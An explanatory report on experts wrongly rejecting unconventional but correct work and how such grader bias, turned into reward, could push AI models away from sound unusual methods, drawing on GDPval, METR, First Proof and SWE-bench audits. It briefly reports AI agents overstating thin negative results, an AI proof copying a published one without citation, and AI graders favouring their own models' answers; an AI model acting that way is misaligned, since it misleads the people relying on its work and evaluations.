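Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way. This fails if one also allows multiples of √−5, because 6 is then both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Number theorists measure the failure with a "class number", which is 1 when factorisation is unique. Carl Friedrich Gauss's work of 1801 led to the conjecture that adding √−d gives class number 1 for only nine values of d: 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there could be at most one more.

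Kurt Heegner published a proof in 1952 that there is no tenth. He was a schoolteacher and radio engineer in Berlin without a university post. He used modular functions, highly symmetrical functions that nineteenth-century mathematicians had studied in great detail, to show that any value of d in the difficult remaining cases must come from a whole-number solution of

2x(x³ + 1) = y²

The equation has six such solutions: (0, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 6) and (2, −6). The first two give d = 3 and 19, the next two give 11 and 67, and the last two give 43 and 163. All six values were already known, and simpler arguments had dealt with the other three known values.

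Few specialists believed Heegner. He had drawn on a textbook by the algebraist Heinrich Weber, which stated some results without complete proofs, and readers thought his argument depended on one of them. They also found his writing hard to follow. In the 1960s Alan Baker and Harold Stark each proved the theorem by other means. Stark, Bryan Birch and Max Deuring then went back to the 1952 paper and found it essentially correct and the supposed gap easy to close. Heegner had died in 1965, before this reassessment.

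The proof was wrongly rejected for about fifteen years, but the cause is harder to establish. Readers knew of a weakness in the textbook and seem to have assumed that it ruined the proof, without following the argument far enough to check. Similarly, the chess specialists rejected a good pawn push because of an objection that had been valid in a nearly identical position. By 1952 fewer mathematicians knew the theory of modular functions in Weber's style, so checking the proof may have seemed not worth the effort. But the author was unknown, his paper was confusing and it relied on a suspect reference, and each of these would have discouraged readers even if he had used a fashionable method.

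When Stark and the others reopened the paper, they also knew that its conclusion was true, because there was by then another proof. That gave them a much better reason to read it patiently than anyone had in 1952.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone diagonally above an opposing stone that presses it towards the edge of the board.

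Players usually make this move from the fourth line against a stone on the third. AlphaGo made it from the fifth line against a stone on the fourth, which lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory along the side. Conventional teaching considers this too generous.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol very strange, and his co-presenter thought at first that it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, said that no human would play the move, but soon began to call it beautiful. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing it at about one in 10,000. The stone later proved useful in the centre of the board, and AlphaGo won.

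This case has less to do with standing, exposition or missing steps than the other three. The commentators applied a sound rule of thumb to a position where a strong player had departed from it. They called the move "strange", which is a milder criticism than "wrong", and changed their assessment within the same game. Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, they also knew the player was strong, since AlphaGo had won the first game.

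The win also did not prove that the move was good, because a player can win after a poor move. Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee found an unexpected move, and AlphaGo answered with a series of odd-looking ones. Observers who took AlphaGo's moves for mistakes were right, and Lee won, but far fewer people remember those moves than the earlier one.

### The rejections that nobody remembers

Anyone who looks for cases of experts rejecting good unconventional work will find Heegner's proof but not the many wrong proofs that the same mathematicians received. Quartz selects cases in the same way when it supports Berg's findings with the first Harry Potter novel, which twelve publishers turned down. A fair assessment of publishers would also have to count the rejected manuscripts that readers would have disliked.

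Suppose a journal receives 1,000 proofs by unusual methods and ten of them are correct. One referee reads them carefully and accepts half of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. By the formula in the first section, that referee's sensitivity (d′) is 2.3, higher than that of nearly all the judges in the experiments. Another referee rejects every unusual proof without reading it.

| Referee | Correct proofs rejected | Wrong proofs rejected | Wrong proofs accepted |
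|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 980 | 10 |
| Rejects everything unusual | 10 | 990 | 0 |

A historian who collected cases of outsiders whose rejected proofs turned out to be correct would find five against the careful referee and ten against the other. Either set would look like convincing evidence of bad judgement, but the historian could not tell from either that one referee was an excellent judge and the other had no judgement at all. The number of cases also depends on how many unusual proofs people send in, which has nothing to do with the referees.

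Louis de Branges's career shows how doubting someone can be sensible and still lead to an error. In 1984 he announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a famous problem in complex analysis. He had made mistaken claims before, and colleagues were slow to take the proof seriously until a group in Leningrad worked through it and confirmed it. He later claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians have not accepted that proof. The first episode alone would suggest that his colleagues should have trusted him.

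Cases also enter the record only if the correct answer becomes known. All four did because something other than the disputed judgement settled the matter or seemed to: a simulation, a completed proof, a second proof by another method, or the result of a game. There is usually no such evidence about a rejected treatment plan or research proposal, so the cases come mostly from mathematics and games, where false rejections are easiest to correct.

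Experts also sometimes accept faulty work. Gwern divides errors in published mathematics into false theorems and true theorems with faulty proofs, and notes that mathematicians have often made mistakes in proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the flaw. Because the theorem is true, they could not have detected the error from its conclusion.

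To avoid the selection problem, a researcher would have to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every submission a journal received in a given year. New readers who don't know the original verdicts would then check all of them, including the accepted ones. The researcher would also need to record how unusual each submission's method was and how complete its argument was, because unusual methods often come with incomplete arguments. Someone who works outside the usual methods can rely on fewer published results and has to explain more. Heegner and Apéry were both doubted at the places where they had explained too little.

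## Experts as graders of AI outputs

Specialists ignored Heegner's proof, but it stayed in print, so Stark and others could go back to it. A wrongly rejected answer from an AI model may be less likely to get a second look, because developers use experts' verdicts to decide how to change their models, and a model can learn to stop giving answers of that kind.

A grader here is a person or program whose judgements developers use to score or train a model. For scoring, developers usually report the share of answers that graders accept, or how often graders prefer the model's work to a human's. For training, they use reinforcement learning, turning each verdict into a number, called a reward, and adjusting the model to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Because expert time is expensive, developers can also train a second model to imitate the experts' verdicts and use it to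 grade answers that no expert will read. If the experts share a distrust of an unfamiliar method, the second model may learn that distrust too.

### A strict judge's verdicts as a reward

The hypothetical judge in the first section accepted 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones when she knew the method, but 60% and 5% when she didn't. Suppose a developer pays a reward of 1 for every answer she accepts and 0 for every answer she rejects. If a method gives the right answer in a share p of cases, its average reward is

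reward = p × H + (1 − p) × F

where H and F are the shares of correct and wrong answers by that method that she accepts. A familiar method that is right 80% of the time earns

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78

and an unfamiliar method that is always right earns 0.60. The familiar method would need to be right only half the time to tie, because 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 is also 0.60.

Most of the damage comes from her false rejections. If she accepted only 5% of the wrong familiar answers, the worse method would still score higher, at 0.73. If she instead accepted 90% of the correct unfamiliar answers, the better method would score higher, at 0.90.

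A second grader, who applies the strict rates to everything, makes more false rejections than the first but ranks the two methods correctly.

| Method | Share of answers that are right | Reward from the first judge | Reward from a judge equally strict with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Unfamiliar | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When H and F are the same for every method, the reward rises with p as long as H is larger than F. Random mistakes therefore shrink the gap between a good method and a bad one without reversing it, and the developer can compensate by collecting more verdicts. More verdicts from the first judge would only make the developer more certain that the worse method is better. A more discerning expert would not obviously solve this, since the first judge's sensitivity is about the same for both methods and the problem is her cut-off. For the same reason,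 it doesn't help much here if evaluating answers is easier than generating them.

Training makes this worse. In a simple form of training, the developer keeps only the accepted answers, and the model then uses each method as often as it appears among them. A model that started out using each method half the time would use the unfamiliar one 43% of the time after one round and 7% of the time after ten. Its average reward would rise from 0.69 to 0.77, while the share of its answers that are right would fall from 90% to 81%. A developer who saw only the reward would think the model had improved. The judge would hardly ever see the unfamiliar method, and would have little chance to learn that it works.

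The judge is invented, and the calculation holds the accuracy of each method fixed, although it would change in real training. The calculation shows how a model would be affected if graders judged familiar and unfamiliar methods differently. Studies of real graders would be needed to establish whether they do.

### Four studies of experts grading AI work

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 come closest to this report's subject. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), researchers graded AI-written papers on the researchers' own questions. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared AI models' work with that of an experienced person in the same job. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians refereed AI-written proofs. METR, an organisation that measures what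 AI models can do, compared open-source software maintainers' decisions with the results of automatic tests in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

| Work graded | Graders | Graders per item | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 research papers | Researchers who had studied the same question | One set of scores per paper | No figure |
| Work products from 44 occupations | People in the same occupation | Three | 71% |
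| 39 mathematical proofs | Specialists in the field | Two or three | Recommendations listed proof by proof |
| 296 changes to software | Maintainers of the projects | One | No figure, but maintainers accepted 68% of human changes that their projects had already adopted |

None of these studies reports separate acceptance rates for correct work that used conventional and unconventional methods. They do report why graders rejected work, and those reasons give some indication of whether a mental set was involved.

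### What the graders objected to

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI outputs under conditions in which a mental set should do a lot of harm. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. For each question, they gave an AI agent, a model that can run programs and experiments by itself, six days and $3,000 worth of model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for the conference. These reviewers had spent months answering the same question in their own way, and they knew that an AI model had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers might have preferred their own approach.

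On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. Their reasons don't look like a distaste for unfamiliar methods. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data, abandoned them quickly, and wrote up the failures as negative results. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" for an agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. That inference would be bad whatever the method. The paper on personalities scored highest on originality, with 3 out of 4, against 2 for quality and 1 for clarity.

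The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, one of which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. That reviewer had no answer of its own to defend, yet it raised many of the same objections as the experts, which makes it less likely that the experts were simply attached to their own approach. It usually recommended a "weak reject", though, where the experts rejected the papers outright. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, since both papers were bad, they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor quality or would have rejected anything. The same is true of the human reviewers, because H can't be estimated for either group without a good AI-written paper in the sample.

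The study also provides little evidence of how much another expert would have agreed, since it covered only two papers and neither got a second opinion. Research reviewing is generally noisy. Leike was reassured by how often two NeurIPS committees agreed, but Kirgis and colleagues report that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Expert grading is noisy in software too. METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with automatic tests that check whether a model's change to the code is right. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 changes that humans had written and the projects had adopted years before. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI models. The maintainers would have adopted only 68% of the human-written changes.

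The maintainers rejected nearly one in three of the human changes, which other maintainers had once approved. This is the closest any of the four studies comes to measuring a rate of false rejection. Some of these rejections may have been fair, because the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and a project's standards can change. On average, they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement seems to have been about final details.

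METR corrected for the noise by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even then, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests. The correction works if maintainers are equally strict with every change. Suppose they accepted 68% of good conventional changes but only 50% of good unusual ones. An agent that always wrote good but unusual changes would then get a corrected score of 74%, as if about a quarter of its work were faulty.

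METR sorted the maintainers' rejections by whether the change failed to fix the problem, broke something else, or was of poor quality, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. Unconventional but working code would presumably fall into the last group, along with untidy code. A maintainer who has to look after the code for years has good reason to want it in the usual form, so turning it down isn't strictly a false rejection, and the maintainer may agree that it works. But if a developer used these decisions as a reward, the model would get 0 for an unusual solution that works, just as it would for a broken one.

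### What agreement between experts can and can't show

The GDPval study has the best measurement of agreement. Each task came from a professional with at least four years' experience (14 on average) and was based on work that person had produced. Other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. The blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognisable style, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

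A verdict scores 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement of two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. The experts agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins with no ties. If the experts' mistakes were independent, each of them would have picked the better piece about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71.

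Experts with the same training can make the same mistake, however, as the two NeurIPS committees could have. High agreement therefore doesn't rule out a shared mental set, and may partly result from one.

Comparing two pieces of work doesn't remove the problem. In the syllogism experiments, a forced choice between two arguments kept leniency out of the result because the two conclusions were equally believable. A model's work and a professional's may well differ in how conventional they are. Suppose that unfamiliar work strikes the hypothetical judge as about one unit less sound, which was one explanation of her strictness. Using the bell curves from the first section, a correct unfamiliar answer would then win only 23% of comparisons with a correct familiar one, and 71% of comparisons with a wrong familiar one. Against the familiar method that is right 80% of the time, the method that is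 always right would win

0.8 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.33

or a third of the comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts review cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to the human's. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. That is roughly what one would expect from ordinary disagreement, since graders agree 71% of the time. The study doesn't show whether experts overturned more verdicts when GPT-5 had done the job in an unusual way. Experts who preferred the human's work mostly cited failures to follow instructions and, for GPT-5, poor formatting. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its formatting and other details more carefully, and had it choose the best of several attempts, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Formatting is part of the quality of a slide deck, so this isn't evidence that appearance misled the graders.

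The researchers also trained a grading model to make comparisons as the experts did. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. A model without special training may do about as well. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compared a model judge's verdicts with those of human experts on GDPval tasks and found that they matched in 23 of 32 cases, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 85%.

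These figures measure how well a program reproduces experts' verdicts, so a program would score higher if it learned the experts' prejudices as well as their knowledge. The GDPval grader has at least one bias of its own. It agrees less with human experts when it grades work by OpenAI's more capable models, and the researchers connect this with evidence that models tend to favour their own answers.

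### Mathematicians and unusual proofs

The First Proof project had the best safeguards against mistaking an unfamiliar proof for a wrong one. Its mathematicians collected ten research problems with unpublished solutions and ran four AI systems on them, which produced 39 proofs. About 30 specialists refereed the proofs during a two-day meeting at Harvard. The organisers hid which system had written each proof by naming the proofs after animals.

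The referees had to weigh correctness most heavily and comment separately on whether the ideas were new. They could rate a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The organisers told them that a correct and comprehensible proof should never be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof in the top two categories.

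Some proofs that passed took a different route from the human one. Problem 3 concerns coins that each land heads with probability p and carry weights adding up to 1. It asks for which values of p the total weight of the heads is at least p with a probability of at least p. (With three equal weights and p = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if two or more coins land heads, which has a probability of 0.352, so the inequality fails.) The mathematicians who posed the problem had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by noticing a connection with a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. One AI system missed that connection and proved the inequality by other means for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for fractions such as 2/7 and 2/9. All three referees judged the mathematics correct and new, and asked only for minor revisions. On Problem 5, about an equation for heat flow with random disturbances,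 a system found a correct proof by a new approach that impressed the referees.

These are real cases of experts accepting correct proofs by methods they did not expect, which the field studies in the previous section could hardly provide. But the cases are few, and the referees had clear instructions and colleagues who could answer questions. An expert who grades answers for hours may read less patiently.

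The referees' verdicts also define what counts as correct, so if all the referees had misjudged a correct but unusual proof, the results would list it as rejected. This is not a serious worry for some rejections. On Problem 3, another system's proof depended on a general claim for which the reviewers constructed an explicit counterexample, and on Problem 1 a system tried to prove that the answer was no when it is yes. Anyone with the relevant knowledge can check a counterexample, whatever method they prefer. A rejection based on a false step is therefore much harder to attribute to a mental set than one based on an unclear argument.

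The referees on Problem 1 agreed about three of the four proofs. One referee thought the fourth was essentially flawless and the other wanted minor revisions, but both verdicts count as a pass. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that AI systems did best on problems that resembled earlier results. All three systems that solved Problem 2 adapted a published proof of a closely related theorem. So correct answers may be conventional more often than not, and a study would need many more problems to estimate how referees treat unconventional ones.

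Reviewers can also reject a proof for reasons unrelated to its correctness. One proof of Problem 2 followed the published one almost line by line, down to the labels in the argument, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper at once, but under their rules it passed with minor revisions. Similarly, when OpenAI announced ten mathematical results obtained while testing a new model, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints about research conduct. Counting such complaints as rejections of AI mathematics would confuse research conduct with the correctness of the proofs.

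In mathematics, proof assistants can also act as graders. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes these programs, which check whether a logical argument establishes the stated claim. They have no preferred method and accept an unusual proof as long as every step follows. A person still has to write the claim in the program's language and could get it wrong, but that mistake would change the question, and the program checks every proof against the same formal statement.

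### Tests with an expected method built in

Automatic tests for software are not always impartial, even though they run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%).

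The largest group, 35.5% of the audited problems, had tests that pass only solutions written in a particular way. One problem involves changing a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of notes about data types. The developer who originally fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests try to load a function with that name, but the problem description never mentions the name. A correct solution that uses a different name, or adds no new function, therefore fails before the tests check what it does.

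Another 18.8% had tests for things that the description doesn't ask for. In one case, the original change fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description given to the model covered only the third. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Only the first group resembles a mental set, because of how the tests arose. A developer solved a problem in one way and wrote tests to confirm that that change worked. The tests were adequate for that purpose, but they became a source of bias when somebody used them to judge everyone else's solutions, as would an answer key for the water jars that lists only 49 − 23 − 3 − 3. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a later audit of the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, identifies the same weakness in tests taken from real software projects.

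Expert review did not catch all of this in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described over-specific tests as a problem when the benchmark was released in 2024, and three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove such cases. A reviewer who has the original solution may find it natural that the tests require it, and not think of other solutions the tests reject.

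In the reward calculation, a test of this kind sets H to 0 for every solution that doesn't follow the expected form, which is worse than anything the hypothetical judge did. It also rewards knowledge unrelated to skill. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass, because they had learned details that the descriptions leave out. On a task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the software had introduced a parameter of that name in a certain version. A model trained on such tests would learn to guess how somebody else had solved the problem.

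The audit's fault rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be most common. If the other 362 problems were sound, the share with faults would be 16%. METR's figure looks much lower. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change on only one problem. The two results may still be compatible, because METR did not choose the 31 changes at random, and with so few problems the true rate could be as high as about 19%. A change can also be wrong on a problem whose tests are faulty, so the review could have missed some faulty tests. METR's maintainers also rejected a third of the human changes, so they would have called some valid changes invalid.

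A faulty test is at least easier to correct than a prejudiced expert. Anyone can read the test, see that it requires `get_annotation`, and rewrite it, and the new version will apply the same standard to every later answer. An expert who rejects unusual solutions may not realize it and, when asked to explain, may only offer sincere complaints about clarity.

### When discounting an odd method is right

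An expert accused of such a prejudice could answer that most odd solutions are wrong, which, as the first section showed, can justify the hypothetical judge's strictness. If a share r of the unfamiliar answers is correct, her strict rates and her lenient ones give equally many right verdicts when

0.60r + 0.95(1 − r) = 0.90r + 0.70(1 − r)

which makes r about 0.45. Below that, she does better by being strict. This treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be for a treatment plan or the software in an aircraft, strictness is the better policy until about 89% of the unfamiliar answers are correct.

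It is also possible to work out what she seems to believe. In signal detection theory, the cut-off that produces the most correct verdicts is

c = ln[(1 − r) / r] / d′

Her c of 0.70 and d′ of 1.90 for unfamiliar methods fit an r of 21%, which means she judges as if 21% of those answers were right. Her figures for familiar methods fit an r of 67%. If those are the true shares, her cut-offs are the best possible.

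A grader's expectations about how often AI answers are good have to match the answers she is grading now, but AI models change faster than a professional's experience accumulates. In GDPval, experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's 12.5% of the time and GPT-5's 39% of the time. A grader who had formed her expectations on the older model would be too strict with the newer one. The commentators on AlphaGo's move 37 were in a better position, since they had just seen AlphaGo win a game.

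Strictness toward unfamiliar answers can be justified and still do harm when the judge's verdicts are used as a reward. Suppose a fifth of the unfamiliar answers are right because the model uses five unfamiliar methods equally often, one always right and the other four always wrong. The strict rates give the right verdict on 88% of these answers and the lenient rates on 74%, so the judge is right to be strict. But the good unfamiliar method then gets an average reward of 0.60, while a familiar method that is right 80% of the time gets 0.78, so training would favour the familiar method. The judge's knowledge of unfamiliar methods in general is a poor guide to one particular method that the model can use thousands of times, though it may be the best guide available to a referee who will see such a proof once.

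The defence is also stronger when checking takes a lot of work. A grader can check 23 − 3 directly, without knowing how often odd answers are right. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Terence Tao has warned that AI systems may produce proofs faster than people can review them. Referees would then have to choose which proofs to read, and would probably leave the odd-looking ones until last. Proof assistants could do much of the checking for them, but there is no equivalent for a new business plan or research programme.

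A developer who knew the judge's rates for each method could undo the distortion without changing her mind about anything. If she accepts a share A of a method's answers, the share that is really correct is

p = (A − F) / (H − F)

For the familiar method this is (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80, and for the unfamiliar one it is (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 1. The formula recovers the true accuracy of both, but only if the developer has separate values of H and F for familiar and unfamiliar methods. To measure those values, experts must judge a mix of conventional and unconventional answers whose correctness is already known from another source. METR's method of resubmitting changes that projects had already adopted comes close, but it would also need a set of bad changes, and someone would have to sort all the changes beforehand by how far they depart from the project's usual practice.
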